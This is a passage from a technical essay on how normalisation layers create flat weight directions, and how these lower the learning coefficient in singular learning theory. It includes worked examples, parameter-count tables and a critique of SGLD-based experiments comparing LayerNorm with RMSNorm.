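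GroupNorm's outputs satisfy one such relation in each of its G groups, so a next layer with m neurons has Gm hidden directions. Softmax outputs sum to one rather than zero, so the next layer gains m hidden directions only if it has a bias. BatchNorm and weight normalisation treat each neuron separately, so they impose no fixed relation between the neurons' outputs.

| Operation | Hidden in the layer before it | In the 64 × 784 example | Hidden in the layer after it |
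|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | d + 2 | 786 | m |
| RMSNorm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BatchNorm (training mode) | 2m | 128 | 0 |
| GroupNorm with G groups (dense) | G(d + 2) | 6,288 for G = 8 | Gm |
| Softmax | d + 1 | 785 | m |
| Weight normalisation | m | 64 | 0 |

In each column, d is the number of inputs and m the number of neurons in the layer whose weights change, and that layer has a bias. The counts are for typical weights. Special settings, such as a neuron that is always off, can hide more changes.

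### A matrix between two LayerNorms

If a matrix has a LayerNorm on both sides, the two counts overlap. Suppose there are no biases, γ is one and β is zero. The LayerNorm before the matrix lets us add a separate constant to each of the m rows without changing the normalised output, and the LayerNorm after it lets us do the same for each of the d columns. Adding the same constant to every weight is counted in both sets, so together they give m + d − 1 directions. Scaling the whole matrix by a common factor adds one more, for a total of m + d.

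We can check this by counting the degrees of freedom that remain. The inputs vary in only d − 1 directions, and after the mean subtraction the outputs vary in only m − 1. The matrix therefore acts through (m − 1)(d − 1) numbers, and the division by the standard deviation makes one of them redundant. A 3 × 3 matrix has nine degrees of freedom, of which 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 matter and six are redundant, as the formula predicts.

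If the entries of γ in the first LayerNorm are not all equal, the shared change adds 1/γ to every row instead of the all-ones vector. If the layer has a bias, shifting all the biases by the same constant is one more hidden change, which brings the total to m + d + 1.

### Key and value biases in attention

In attention, softmax normalises across tokens rather than across the neurons of a layer, so the d + 1 in the table does not apply. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce a query, a key and a value for each token. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, usually divided by a constant. Softmax turns each query's scores into attention weights that sum to one, and the output for that query is the weighted average of the values.

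It does make the bias of the key matrix redundant. If b_K is that bias, the score of a query q with the key of token t is

q · (W_K xₜ + b_K) = q · W_K xₜ + q · b_K

Softmax cancels any constant added to all of a query's scores, so it hides changes to the key bias b_K. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, noticed this when they expanded the product of queries and keys into four terms. For a given query, the two terms that contain b_K are the same for every key. The query bias b_Q also appears in one of the other two terms, where it does matter because its dot product differs from key to key.

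Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved the same result and tested it on pretrained models. They replaced all the key biases in the language models RoBERTa and BART with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5. On 100 sentences from Wikipedia, the final activations changed by at most 0.0001, which they attribute to rounding. Replacing the query or value biases in the same way changed some activations by up to 100. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the larger RoBERTa kept its accuracy of 90.6% with random key biases, but its accuracy fell to 41.0% with random query biases and 31.8% with random value biases.

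Namazifar and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch without key biases, and its average test loss was 2.9250, compared with 2.9251 with them. Removing key biases saves only about 0.01% of a transformer layer's parameters, but the share is larger in BitFit, a fine-tuning method that trains only the biases. Freezing BART's key biases in BitFit removed 11% of the trained parameters and made no significant difference to its summaries.

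The proof assumes that the same b_K enters every score, which is false in models with rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Because b_K is rotated by a different angle at each position, q · b_K varies across tokens and softmax cannot cancel it. None of the models that Namazifar and colleagues tested uses RoPE.

Without RoPE, W_K keeps its hidden directions after LayerNorm even if β is nonzero and the key layer has no bias. Adding c(1/γ)ᵀ to W_K, where c is now a vector, shifts every key by the same vector kc, and softmax cancels this shift just as it cancels a change in the key bias.

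The value bias b_V is redundant for another reason. The attention weights sum to one, so b_V shifts the weighted average of the values by exactly b_V, whatever the weights are. The output matrix W_O maps this shift to a constant vector W_O b_V, which the output bias b_O could supply instead. Setting b_V to zero and adding W_O b_V to b_O therefore leaves the output unchanged. The random value biases did so much damage because b_O was not adjusted to compensate.

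### When two layers compensate

Moving b_V into b_O differs from the changes in the table because no operation discards b_V. Changing b_V affects the output, so b_O has to change to cancel the effect. Similarly, in ReLU's rescaling symmetry, a neuron's outgoing weights have to shrink as its incoming weights grow. With BatchNorm in place of ReLU, doubling the incoming weights would have no effect in training mode, so the outgoing weights could stay the same.

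Zhao and colleagues describe the difference by how an operation responds to a change in its input. BatchNorm is invariant to multiplication by a positive factor, meaning its output stays the same. ReLU is equivariant, meaning its output is multiplied by the same factor, which the next layer can divide out.

The ReLU symmetry and weight changes that the next operation discards both create exactly flat directions. The ReLU symmetry disappears if the outgoing weights are frozen, because they can no longer compensate, but the discarded changes stay hidden. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* uses this difference to isolate the effect of LayerNorm. It considers one weight matrix at a time and freezes all the others.

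The learned parameters of a norm also have compensating symmetries. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) uses the fact that γ can be absorbed into the next matrix, and β into the next bias, without changing the network's output. If γᵢ doubles, halving column i of the next matrix restores the output. In a transformer, the query, key and value matrices usually read from the same norm, so all three have to change.

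After absorbing γ in this way, Li and Shen can rotate the whole residual stream of a transformer. Every matrix that writes to the stream applies the rotation, and because RMSNorm preserves it, every matrix that reads from the stream has to reverse it. Li and Shen use such symmetries to align separately trained models before averaging their weights.

### Query-key normalisation

Queries and keys form another compensating pair. An attention layer usually has several heads, each with its own queries and keys of some width h. Multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible h × h matrix leaves the scores unchanged if the inverse transpose multiplies its key matrix. For h = 64, the width of a head in the language model BERT-base, this gives 64² = 4,096 flat directions per head. (RoPE allows only some of them.)

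Many recent models normalise the queries and keys before taking their dot product. Gould and Tanaka (2024), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization*, note that the scores then don't depend on the scale of either the query matrix W_Q or the key matrix W_K. Without normalisation, doubling W_Q leaves the scores unchanged only if W_K is halved. Normalisation lets either matrix double on its own without changing the scores, so each normalised projection has one hidden scale.

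Raschka's example code in *QK-Norm* applies an RMSNorm across the width of a single head, so every query head and every key head has its own free scale. RoPE does not break this symmetry because it comes after the norm, when the vectors no longer depend on the scale. Gould and Tanaka write the norm as a LayerNorm, which would also hide the column shifts. A query matrix that reads from the stream through one LayerNorm and feeds another has the m + d hidden directions derived above for a matrix between two LayerNorms. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) also normalises the values, which gives the value matrix a hidden scale.

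Query-key normalisation hides the scales of the query and key weights, but it can still lower the total number of flat directions. Without it, a head of width 64 has 4,096 flat directions, because any invertible matrix applied to the queries can be cancelled by a matching change to the keys. RMSNorm preserves rotations but not general invertible matrices, so most of these directions are lost. If the normalisation has no learned scale, 2,016 directions remain from rotating the queries and keys together, and the two hidden scales bring the total to 2,018. A learned scale with unequal entries breaks most of the rotations as well.

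The norm discards lengths that the network can use. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in ordinary attention, a longer query concentrates attention on fewer tokens, and a key's length affects how strongly other tokens attend to it. In models with 190 million parameters, swapping key lengths between different texts while keeping the keys' directions raised the loss by 0.188 with ordinary attention but by only 0.00012 with query-key normalisation. The norm removes the length of every token's query and key, apart from a small remainder due to ε. Yet it hides only one weight direction per projection, because a weight change is hidden only if it stretches all queries, or all keys, by the same factor.

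Tao and colleagues name OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use query-key normalisation, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it in a model with 688 billion parameters. But Raschka reports that Cohere dropped it from Tiny Aya because it could interact badly with long contexts.

RMSNorm has largely displaced LayerNorm on the residual stream. Course material from Oakland University presents pre-norm RMSNorm as the common choice in state-of-the-art code of 2025 and 2026. In models that use RMSNorm on the stream, the largest counts in the table do not apply, and the matrices that read from the stream have no 1/γ direction. A.X K2 follows its RMSNorm with a gate that can weaken individual entries, but a gate that receives only the normalised vector cannot restore the discarded scale.

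A norm at a layer's output hides changes in the scale of the layer's last weights. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes RMSNorms before and after each mixture-of-experts layer, which contains many small MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token. Multiplying the last matrices of all these MLPs, and any output biases, by the same factor rescales the layer's output, and the second RMSNorm cancels the change. The factor must be the same for every MLP because the norm acts on the sum of their outputs.

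## Why does each flat direction lower Bayesian complexity by one half?

A Bayesian statistician does not settle on one choice of weights. The calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution φ(w) over all weight settings, and averages over it the probability that the model assigns to the training data. For n independent examples, this average is

p(x₁, …, x_n) = ∫ φ(w) p(x₁|w) ⋯ p(x_n|w) dw

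The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of this number, so it is low when the model makes the data probable. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, notes that statisticians often choose between models by minimising it. For large n it behaves as

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (M − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

The loss on one example is minus the logarithm of its probability, and L_n(w₀) is the average loss at the best weights w₀. The learning coefficient is λ, and the multiplicity M is a whole number. When M is 1, as it usually is, the third term is zero. Logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e in probability.

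If two models fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ has the lower free energy once n is large enough. In a regular model, the best weights are unique and the loss rises quadratically in every direction around them. Its λ is half the number of parameters, which gives the classical Bayesian information criterion: each parameter adds ½ log n. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, explains that in other models λ takes the place of half the parameter count. Bushnaq and colleagues accordingly call 2λ, measured on their behavioural loss, the effective parameter count. (λ also appears in the expected loss on new data, as λ/n.)

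### One curved weight and one flat weight

The one half comes from a short integral. Take a model with a single weight w, which predicts that each example is drawn from a normal distribution with mean w and variance one. Let the prior be uniform between −5 and 5. The average loss then exceeds its minimum by ½(w − w₀)², so the probability of the data is

e^(−nL_n(w₀)) × (1/10) × ∫ e^(−n(w − w₀)²/2) dw = e^(−nL_n(w₀)) × (1/10) × √(2π/n)

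if w₀ is not too close to the edge of the prior. With 100 examples, the part after the first factor is 0.025, which adds 3.7 nats to the free energy. With 10,000 examples it is 0.0025 and adds 6.0 nats. A hundred times more data makes the range of acceptable weights ten times narrower, and the cost rises by 2.3 nats, or ½ log 100.

If the model has a second weight v that doesn't affect its predictions, the integral over v contains only v's prior, which integrates to one for any n. The second weight therefore adds nothing to the free energy, although it doubles the parameter count.

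The same happens with p weights of which k directions are flat. Near the best weights, one can choose coordinates u₁, …, u_p so that the last k run along the flat directions. Suppose that the expected excess loss K, which is how far the expected loss lies above its minimum, is quadratic in the others:

K = ½(h₁u₁² + … + h_(p−k)u_(p−k)²)

The integral of e^(−nK) splits into one factor per coordinate. A curved coordinate gives √(2π/(nhᵢ)), which shrinks as n^(−1/2). A flat coordinate gives a constant. The product shrinks as n^(−(p−k)/2), and taking minus the logarithm gives

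λ = (p − k)/2

The curvatures hᵢ change only the bounded remainder. A steep direction and a very shallow one each eventually add ½ log n, though for the shallow one this may take a lot of data.

For a scaling symmetry, the flat coordinate can be the length of the weight vector, and the other coordinates can be angles. Changing to these coordinates multiplies the integrand by a factor that doesn't depend on n, so the change doesn't affect λ.

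The reduction of one half is relative to p/2, the value from counting every weight, not to the λ of the same network with its redundant weights removed. A bias before BatchNorm in training mode adds one parameter and one flat direction, so p − k is the same with or without it. Dropping these biases, as Ioffe and Szegedy did, therefore leaves λ unchanged.

### When the bound is exact

Most networks are not quadratic in every remaining direction, and then (p − k)/2 is only an upper limit. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, states the general result, which is Theorem 7.3 of Watanabe's 2009 book. If K stays at zero while k of the p coordinates vary freely, and the prior density is positive there, then

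λ ≤ (p − k)/2

A direction in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic brings λ below this limit. With K = u⁴, the substitution u = s/n^(1/4) gives

∫ e^(−nu⁴) du = n^(−1/4) ∫ e^(−s⁴) ds

so λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2. In general, as Shirodkar also finds, a direction in which K rises as u^(2q) contributes 1/(2q). Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, suggests reading such a direction as 1/q of a parameter.

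Kurumadani works through a model with a quadratic, a quartic and a flat direction. Somebody picks one of two coins, tosses it twice and reports the number of heads. The three parameters are each coin's probability of heads and the probability of picking the first coin. Suppose the reports really come from a fair coin. If both coins in the model are fair, it makes no difference which one is picked, so the third parameter is flat. Making both coins favour heads changes the predictions at first order, and K rises quadratically. If the coins instead move apart, to ½ + δ and ½ − δ, and each is equally likely to be picked, the probability of two heads only rises from ¼ to ¼ + δ², and K rises as 8δ⁴. The quadratic, quartic and flat directions contribute ½, ¼ and 0, so Kurumadani gets λ = ¾, where the bound gives 1.

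Near a minimum of the loss, λ is at least half the rank of the Hessian, because the rank is the number of directions with nonzero curvature and each of them contributes a full one half. If the rank is p − k, this lower limit equals the upper limit, so λ is exactly (p − k)/2.

*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves a statement of this kind for networks with polynomial activations. Let D be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the symmetry group. If the output changes to first order along all D remaining directions at every weight setting that computes the target function, then λ = D/2. If it does so along only r of them at some interior setting that meets a technical condition, then λ is at most (D + r)/4. That amounts to one half for each of the r directions and at most one quarter for each of the others, because the lowest-order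 term of a nonnegative loss without a quadratic term is of fourth order or higher.

In one of Graziani's examples, a single neuron squares its input, so the network outputs ba²x². Doubling a and dividing b by four leaves the output unchanged, which gives one flat direction. If the target function is not zero, the loss is quadratic in the other direction and λ is ½. If the target is zero, the network can reach it with a = 0 and any b. Moving a away from zero then changes the output in proportion to a² and the loss in proportion to a⁴, so λ falls to ¼. The architecture and its symmetry are the same in both cases, so λ depends on the target function as well as on the network.

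A linear layer trained with squared error avoids these complications because its loss is exactly quadratic in W. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* uses this to derive the exact value λ = m·d_s/2 for a layer with m neurons and inputs that span d_s dimensions. LayerNorm reduces d_s from d to d − 1, which lowers λ by m/2. For a deep network with p parameters, the paper proves only an upper bound on λ of (p − m(d − d_s))/2. It conjectures that λ is exactly m/2 lower for each normalised matrix when all other weights are frozen.

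### What the multiplicity counts

Flat sets can also cross. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and its output is uvx. If the target is the zero function, K is proportional to u²v², and the best weights lie on the lines u = 0 and v = 0, which cross at the origin. The Hessian is zero there, so half its rank is also zero. But λ is ½, the same as for a single line, and the crossing raises the multiplicity to 2.

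The third term of the expansion then lowers the free energy by log log n, which is 2.2 nats at n = 10,000. A hundred times more data increases this reduction by only 0.4 nats. The multiplicity is 1 when the symmetries account for all the flat directions and the loss is quadratic in the remaining directions.

### The volume of nearly optimal weights

The learning coefficient can also be defined without any data. Let V(t) be the prior probability of all weight settings whose expected loss lies within t of the minimum. Watanabe shows that for small t

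V(t) is proportional to t^λ (−log t)^(M−1)

so λ measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. In a quadratic direction with K = ½hu², the weights within tolerance satisfy |u| < √(2t/h), and this range shrinks as t^(1/2). In a quartic direction it shrinks as t^(1/4). In a flat direction it doesn't shrink at all.

The two definitions agree because an excess loss of t per example adds up to nt nats over n examples. If t is well below 1/n, the total is less than one nat, and the data can hardly distinguish these weights from the best ones. Roughly V(1/n) of the prior therefore remains after n examples. With multiplicity 1, the negative logarithm of this volume is λ log n plus a constant.

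### Separate copies and endless orbits

Permutations and sign changes don't affect λ because they only multiply the volume by a constant. The layer of three tanh neurons described earlier has 48 equivalent weight settings. Under a prior that treats them alike, the volume around all 48 is 48 times the volume around one, for every small t. This lowers the free energy by log 48, or 3.9 nats, regardless of the number of examples n. A flat direction lowers it by ½ log n, which is 4.6 nats at n = 10,000 and grows with n.

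*Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) applies both facts to a graph attention model where only the query and key matrices are trained. Relabelling the graph's nodes is a finite symmetry and leaves λ unchanged. Any invertible h × h matrix can be applied to the queries and cancelled in the keys. These matrices form a continuous family of dimension h², which lowers λ by h²/2, or 2,048 for a head of width 64. The result assumes that the product of the query and key matrices has full rank h and that any change in this product changes the softmax output. LayerNorm before the head would violate the second assumption, because the key matrix could then shift every key by the same vector without changing the softmax output.

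Under a proper prior, the volume V(t) is finite even though some orbits are infinitely long, such as the ray of rescaled weights before a LayerNorm and the line along which one can shift a column. The prior integrates to one, so it gives any orbit, however long, only a finite share of the probability. V(t) would be infinite under a uniform density on all of weight space, which is not a probability distribution because it doesn't integrate to one.

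With a Gaussian prior on the 3 × 2 matrix, the flat directions drop out of the calculation completely. Suppose that the six weights are independent with mean zero and equal variance, that LayerNorm without ε comes next, and that the measured outputs carry Gaussian noise. The weights can be rewritten as:

- two column means
- the overall length of what is left after subtracting the column means
- three angles that give its direction.

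Under this prior, the column means, the length and the angles are independent, and LayerNorm's output depends only on the angles. The integrals over the column means and the length therefore equal one for every n, which leaves only an integral over the three angles. With the earlier weight rows, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), and at least three inputs of which no two are multiples of each other, the loss is quadratic in all three angles, so λ is exactly 3/2.

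RMSNorm removes only the length of the whole matrix, so five angles remain.

| Model | λ | λ log n at n = 10,000 | Shrinkage of V(t) when t falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six parameters, all curved | 3 | 27.6 nats | 1,000,000 times |
| 3 × 2 matrix before RMSNorm | 2.5 | 23.0 nats | 100,000 times |
| 3 × 2 matrix before LayerNorm | 1.5 | 13.8 nats | 1,000 times |

At n = 10,000, LayerNorm's three flat directions therefore raise the log probability of the data by 13.8 nats over a regular six-parameter model that fits equally well. This makes the data about a million times more probable, apart from a constant factor that doesn't depend on n.

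Watanabe's theorems assume that the weights come from a bounded, closed region, which is stricter than assuming a proper prior. Such a region cuts off every endless orbit at its edge. Graziani points out that the condition for equality must then hold at the edge too, because otherwise λ could depend on the region's shape there. For an exact symmetry, the number of directions that affect the output is the same everywhere on an orbit, so checking one point of the orbit is enough.

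Jeffreys' prior is an exception to the bound λ ≤ p/2. This prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the weights. In a singular model the prior is zero at the singular points, and Watanabe notes that λ is then at least p/2. For a network with an exact continuous symmetry, the determinant is zero at every weight setting, so Jeffreys' prior cannot be defined until one removes the redundant parameters.

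### How much data reveals the effect of ε?

The scale direction is only approximately flat because LayerNorm adds ε to the variance. If z has variance one, LayerNorm multiplies its centred values by 1/√(1 + ε). Doubling the weights and biases raises the variance to four, which changes the factor on the original centred values to 1/√(1 + ε/4). The two factors differ by about 3ε/8, or about 4 parts in a million for ε = 10⁻⁵.

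With Gaussian noise of variance one on each output, the expected excess loss is half the square of this difference, ½ × (3.75 × 10⁻⁶)², or 7 × 10⁻¹² nats per output value. This adds up to one nat after about 1.4 × 10¹¹ examples. With far fewer examples, the original and doubled weights cannot be distinguished using the data, and the scale direction counts as flat.

A layer with 1,000 measured outputs would need only a thousandth as many examples to reach the threshold, and less noise would lower the number further. If the variance of z is 0.001 instead of one, ε is 1% of the variance, and about 145,000 examples are enough for a single output. A learned γ raises the threshold, because only differences in variance between examples can then reveal the scale of the weights. If every example had the same variance, a slightly smaller γ would exactly cancel the effect of larger weights. Large language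 models train on trillions of tokens, so we can't assume that the scale direction stays hidden in every model.

Mean shifts before a LayerNorm, by contrast, stay exactly flat whatever ε is, so no amount of data can determine them. The one scale direction becomes an ordinary parameter with either norm because of ε. In the limit of infinite data, the 3 × 2 matrix therefore has λ = 3 with RMSNorm, which has no exact flat direction left, and λ = 2 with LayerNorm, which keeps its two column shifts.

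Shirodkar distinguishes sloppy directions, where the Fisher information is small but not zero, from dead directions, where it is zero at the best weights. The scale direction is sloppy when the normalisation layer includes the small constant ε.

### A learning coefficient for a given amount of data

A limit that starts to apply only at 10¹¹ examples says little about a model trained on 10,000. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define a learning coefficient at a chosen loss scale t:

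λ(t) = t × d(log V(t))/dt

This is the slope of log V against log t. As t goes to zero, it approaches the ordinary λ. At a larger t, only the directions that raise the loss noticeably on that scale contribute to the slope. For n examples, the relevant t is roughly 1/n.

Their illustration is a single weight with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Far from zero the quartic term dominates, and λ(t) is close to ¼. Very near zero the quadratic term dominates, and λ(t) approaches ½. The two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴, so the change happens at a loss of order c⁴. (Bushnaq and colleagues print c^(1/4), which appears to be a slip.) Differentiating the volume gives

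λ(t) = (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²)

where w is the weight at which the loss equals t. At the crossover itself this is ⅓. For c = 0.1, the values are as follows.

| Loss scale t | Corresponding number of examples | λ(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.26 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.36 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.50 |

The scale direction of a normalised layer changes similarly, but its contribution to λ(t) starts from zero instead of ¼, because without ε, moving along it doesn't change the loss. For the 3 × 2 matrix with LayerNorm, unit variance and ε = 10⁻⁵, λ(t) is about 1.5 when t is small but well above 10⁻¹¹, and rises towards 2 below that. The figure of 13.8 nats at n = 10,000 therefore still holds.

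Estimates of λ also depend on the scale of the loss. They usually come from sampling weights at some inverse temperature, a factor that multiplies the loss, so changing it acts like changing n. The criterion in Watanabe's 2012 paper uses an inverse temperature of 1/log n, which at n = 10,000 weights the loss as if there were about 1,100 examples. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) argues that estimates for language models reflect an effective loss, made up of the patterns strong enough to register, and that changing the inverse temperature changes which patterns count.

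*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* uses this point to criticise singular learning theory, the theory built around λ. Its example is a network with one input, 128 tanh neurons, no biases and 256 weights, trained to output zero. Setting all 128 outgoing weights to zero leaves the 128 incoming weights free, so the bound gives λ ≤ (256 − 128)/2 = 64, and the post takes 64 as the exact value. But the output can be written as a sum of increasingly wiggly polynomials whose coefficients shrink exponentially, and at any realistic n only the first few terms are large enough to matter. In the post's sampling experiment, the measured learning coefficient grew roughly as the square of log n and stayed far below 64. The post estimates that it would reach its limiting value only with an astronomically large data set.

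A mean shift before LayerNorm is flat at every loss scale, so this objection doesn't apply to the exact symmetries. It does apply to using (p − k)/2 to predict the measured value, because many of the remaining p − k directions may also look flat. It also affects comparisons between networks with and without a normalisation layer. Kühn and Rosenow found that CIFAR-10 images barely vary along thousands of input directions. If a normalisation layer removed one of those directions exactly, λ could fall by m/2 in the limit of infinite data, while λ(t) at the actual sample size would hardly change.

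## Does LayerNorm lower complexity more than RMSNorm?

LayerNorm lowers the learning coefficient λ of the layer that follows it, and RMSNorm does not. In *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*, Chun proved that the drop is m/2 for a single linear layer with m neurons trained with squared error.

The theorem assumes a realisable target, meaning that some weight matrix W* fits the data perfectly. Write δᵢ for the difference between row i of W and row i of W*. The average squared error is then

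K = δ₁ᵀSδ₁ + … + δ_mᵀSδ_m

where S is a d × d table whose entry in row j and column k is the average of xⱼx_k over the inputs. A change in row i has no effect if δᵢ is perpendicular to every input. In all other directions the error grows quadratically. If the inputs span d_s dimensions, each row therefore has d_s curved directions, and the m rows have m·d_s between them. Each curved direction contributes one half, so λ = m·d_s/2.

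If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution before the norm, S is the identity matrix after RMSNorm, so all d directions are equally curved. LayerNorm's outputs also have length √d, but they spread over only d − 1 directions. With five inputs, S has five eigenvalues of 1 after RMSNorm. After LayerNorm, it has four eigenvalues of 1.25 and one of 0, which belongs to the all-ones vector. A layer with four neurons therefore has λ = 10 after RMSNorm and λ = 8 after LayerNorm.

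The drop is 1/d of the original λ, whatever the number of neurons. That is 20% with five inputs but only 0.13% with 768.

### How sampling estimates λ

For a single linear layer, anyone can calculate λ by counting. For most networks nobody can, so researchers estimate it. Chun used the estimator that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. It lets the weights wander randomly around their trained values w* and records how much the loss rises on average:

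estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of examples and β is the inverse temperature, which Lau and colleagues set to 1/log n. The weights wander by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which changes them at each step by

Δw = (ε/2) × (−nβ × gradient of the loss + γ(w* − w)) + noise

The first term in the brackets moves the weights downhill, using the gradient on a small batch of examples. The second pulls them back towards w*, with a strength γ that the researcher chooses. The noise has variance ε, which also sets the step size.

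The rise in loss measures λ because each curved direction adds the same amount to it, however steep the direction is. If the loss rises as ½hu² along a direction u, and we ignore the pull, the sampled values of u have variance 1/(nβh). The loss then rises by ½h/(nβh) = 1/(2nβ) on average, and multiplying by nβ gives ½. A flat direction adds nothing, so for a linear layer the estimator gives half the number of curved directions.

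Lau and colleagues checked their estimator on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Mathematicians have derived exact learning coefficients for these networks, and the estimates agreed with them for models of up to 100 million parameters. But the exact value was the smallest learning coefficient among all optimal weights, so it is only a lower bound for the particular weights sampled.

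Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built a stricter benchmark where λ is known at each tested point, and SGLD did less well on it. SGLD was sensitive to the step size, and many runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. It consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate points. In a small language model, too large a step could produce a plausible but wrong estimate with no warning sign. RMSProp-SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size to each weight, was accurate over a wider range of settings, and its failures were easier to notice.

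Chun used plain SGLD to estimate complexity. LayerNorm makes the next layer more degenerate, so if the estimates are too low at degenerate points, they could exaggerate the drop in complexity.

### Measuring the two norms

In Chun's experiments, a student learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher with the same architecture on 2,000 normally distributed inputs. The teacher is a linear layer with fixed random weights. In the three versions, inputs go straight into the layer, pass through LayerNorm first, or pass through RMSNorm first, with no learned scale or offset in either norm. The layer's matrix is the only one in the model, so a difference in λ can only come from the inputs that reach it.

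After training, Chun ran three SGLD chains, discarded the first 4,000 steps of each and recorded the next 4,000. The results are medians over five random seeds. Chun presents them as weight-refined estimates. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used such estimates in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* to measure one part of a network while holding the rest fixed. In a model with one matrix, there are no other weights to hold fixed, so the refined estimate is the same as the ordinary one.

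Chun first varied the number of neurons, m, from 2 to 10, with 12 inputs. Up to eight neurons, the drop under LayerNorm was consistent with m/2, though the scatter grew with m. Chun then used four neurons with 6, 10, 14 and 18 inputs, and the drop stayed close to the predicted 2.0. With RMSNorm, the drop was close to zero throughout.

The measurement failed with ten neurons. The predicted drop is 5.0, but Chun measured 3.68 with a standard deviation of 2.07. Some seeds gave about 3 and others between 7 and 8. Chun attributes the failure to the sampler and does not count the result as a confirmation.

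A modest relative error would be enough to cause this. The exact λ is 60 without a norm and 55 with LayerNorm, so the drop of 5 is small compared with either value. Independent errors of 2.5% in each would give the difference a standard deviation of about 2, and Chun's estimates for smaller layers already vary by around 2% between seeds. Lau and colleagues recommend tuning the settings separately for each model size, because larger models tend to need smaller steps. Chun adjusted the pull γ for layer size but kept the same step size.

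### Does the tested layer have a bias?

Chun also tested inputs from four surfaces of known shape, using a layer with five inputs and four neurons. The first surface is the flat hyperplane x₅ = 0. On the other three, x₅ is a curved function of the other four coordinates. For example, on the paraboloid, x₅ is the sum of their squares.

The last two columns of the table give the exact λ for a layer without a bias, which is how Chun describes the layer, and for a layer with a bias.

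| Inputs | Measured λ | Exact λ, no bias | Exact λ, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, unrestricted | 12.05 ± 0.28 | 10 | 12 |
| Paraboloid | 11.95 ± 0.22 | 10 | 12 |
| Hyperboloid | 11.90 ± 0.36 | 10 | 12 |
| Saddle | 12.11 ± 0.16 | 10 | 12 |
| Flat hyperplane | 9.94 ± 0.15 | 8 | 10 |

Restricting the inputs to the hyperplane lowers the estimate by 2.11, close to the predicted 2, and restricting them to the curved surfaces hardly changes it. But every measured value is about 2 above the exact value for a layer without a bias. If each of the four neurons had a bias, λ would be m(d + 1)/2 = 12 for unrestricted inputs and 10 for the hyperplane, and all five measurements would be within 1% of the exact values.

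So the layer in this experiment probably had a bias. PyTorch, the most common library for such work, adds one to a linear layer by default. A later experiment of Chun's supports this reading. On normal inputs, it gave 10.38 for a layer that Chun describes as having no bias and 12.40 for one with a bias.

The bias doesn't affect the size of the drop, since 12 − 10 equals 10 − 8. It does make the estimator look more accurate, because its estimates would otherwise be 19% to 24% too high in every row. There is also no sign here that the SGLD estimate is too low for the more degenerate layer.

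### Span and curvature

Chun concludes that λ drops when the inputs lie on a flat surface, and that any curvature prevents the drop. This is correct for the surfaces in the table, which all have one dimension fewer than the space around them. A curved surface of that dimension cannot fit inside a hyperplane, so its points span the whole space.

LayerNorm's own outputs show that the rule isn't general. With three inputs, they lie on a circle, which is curved everywhere. But the circle lies in a plane through the origin, so the next layer gets no input in the direction perpendicular to that plane, and λ falls by m/2. Conversely, the hyperplane x₅ = 1 is flat, but its points span all five dimensions because it doesn't pass through the origin, so λ doesn't fall for a layer without a bias.

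The formula m·d_s/2 is correct in both cases because it depends only on the linear span. In a layer with a bias, λ depends instead on the affine span, and if this span has dimension a, then λ = m(a + 1)/2. The hyperplanes x₅ = 0 and x₅ = 1 both have a = 4, so they give the same λ with a bias.

Chun also gives a topological reason why RMSNorm keeps the full λ. RMSNorm's outputs lie on a closed sphere with one dimension fewer than the space, and such a sphere can't fit inside a hyperplane. Chun conjectures that this guarantees the full λ at any scale, even in estimates from limited data, because normalisation fixes the sphere's size.

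A learned scale alone can break such a guarantee. If RMSNorm's γ is 1 for four entries and 0.001 for the fifth, the sphere becomes a very thin ellipsoid. It still has the topology of a sphere and spans five dimensions, so the exact λ doesn't change. But the fifth entry barely varies, and an estimate from a few thousand examples would miss most of its contribution.

### How much variation does the estimator detect?

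Chun studied this problem by adding a bump to the flat hyperplane. The fifth coordinate becomes

x₅ = A × exp(−αr²)

where r is the distance of the other four coordinates from zero, A is the height of the bump, and a larger α makes it narrower. Any bump, however low, makes the inputs span five dimensions. The exact λ therefore jumps by 2 as soon as A is greater than zero. The estimate rises gradually instead.

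The formula for one curved direction explains most of this once it includes the pull towards w*. The pull reduces the variance of u from 1/(nβh) to 1/(nβh + γ), so the direction contributes

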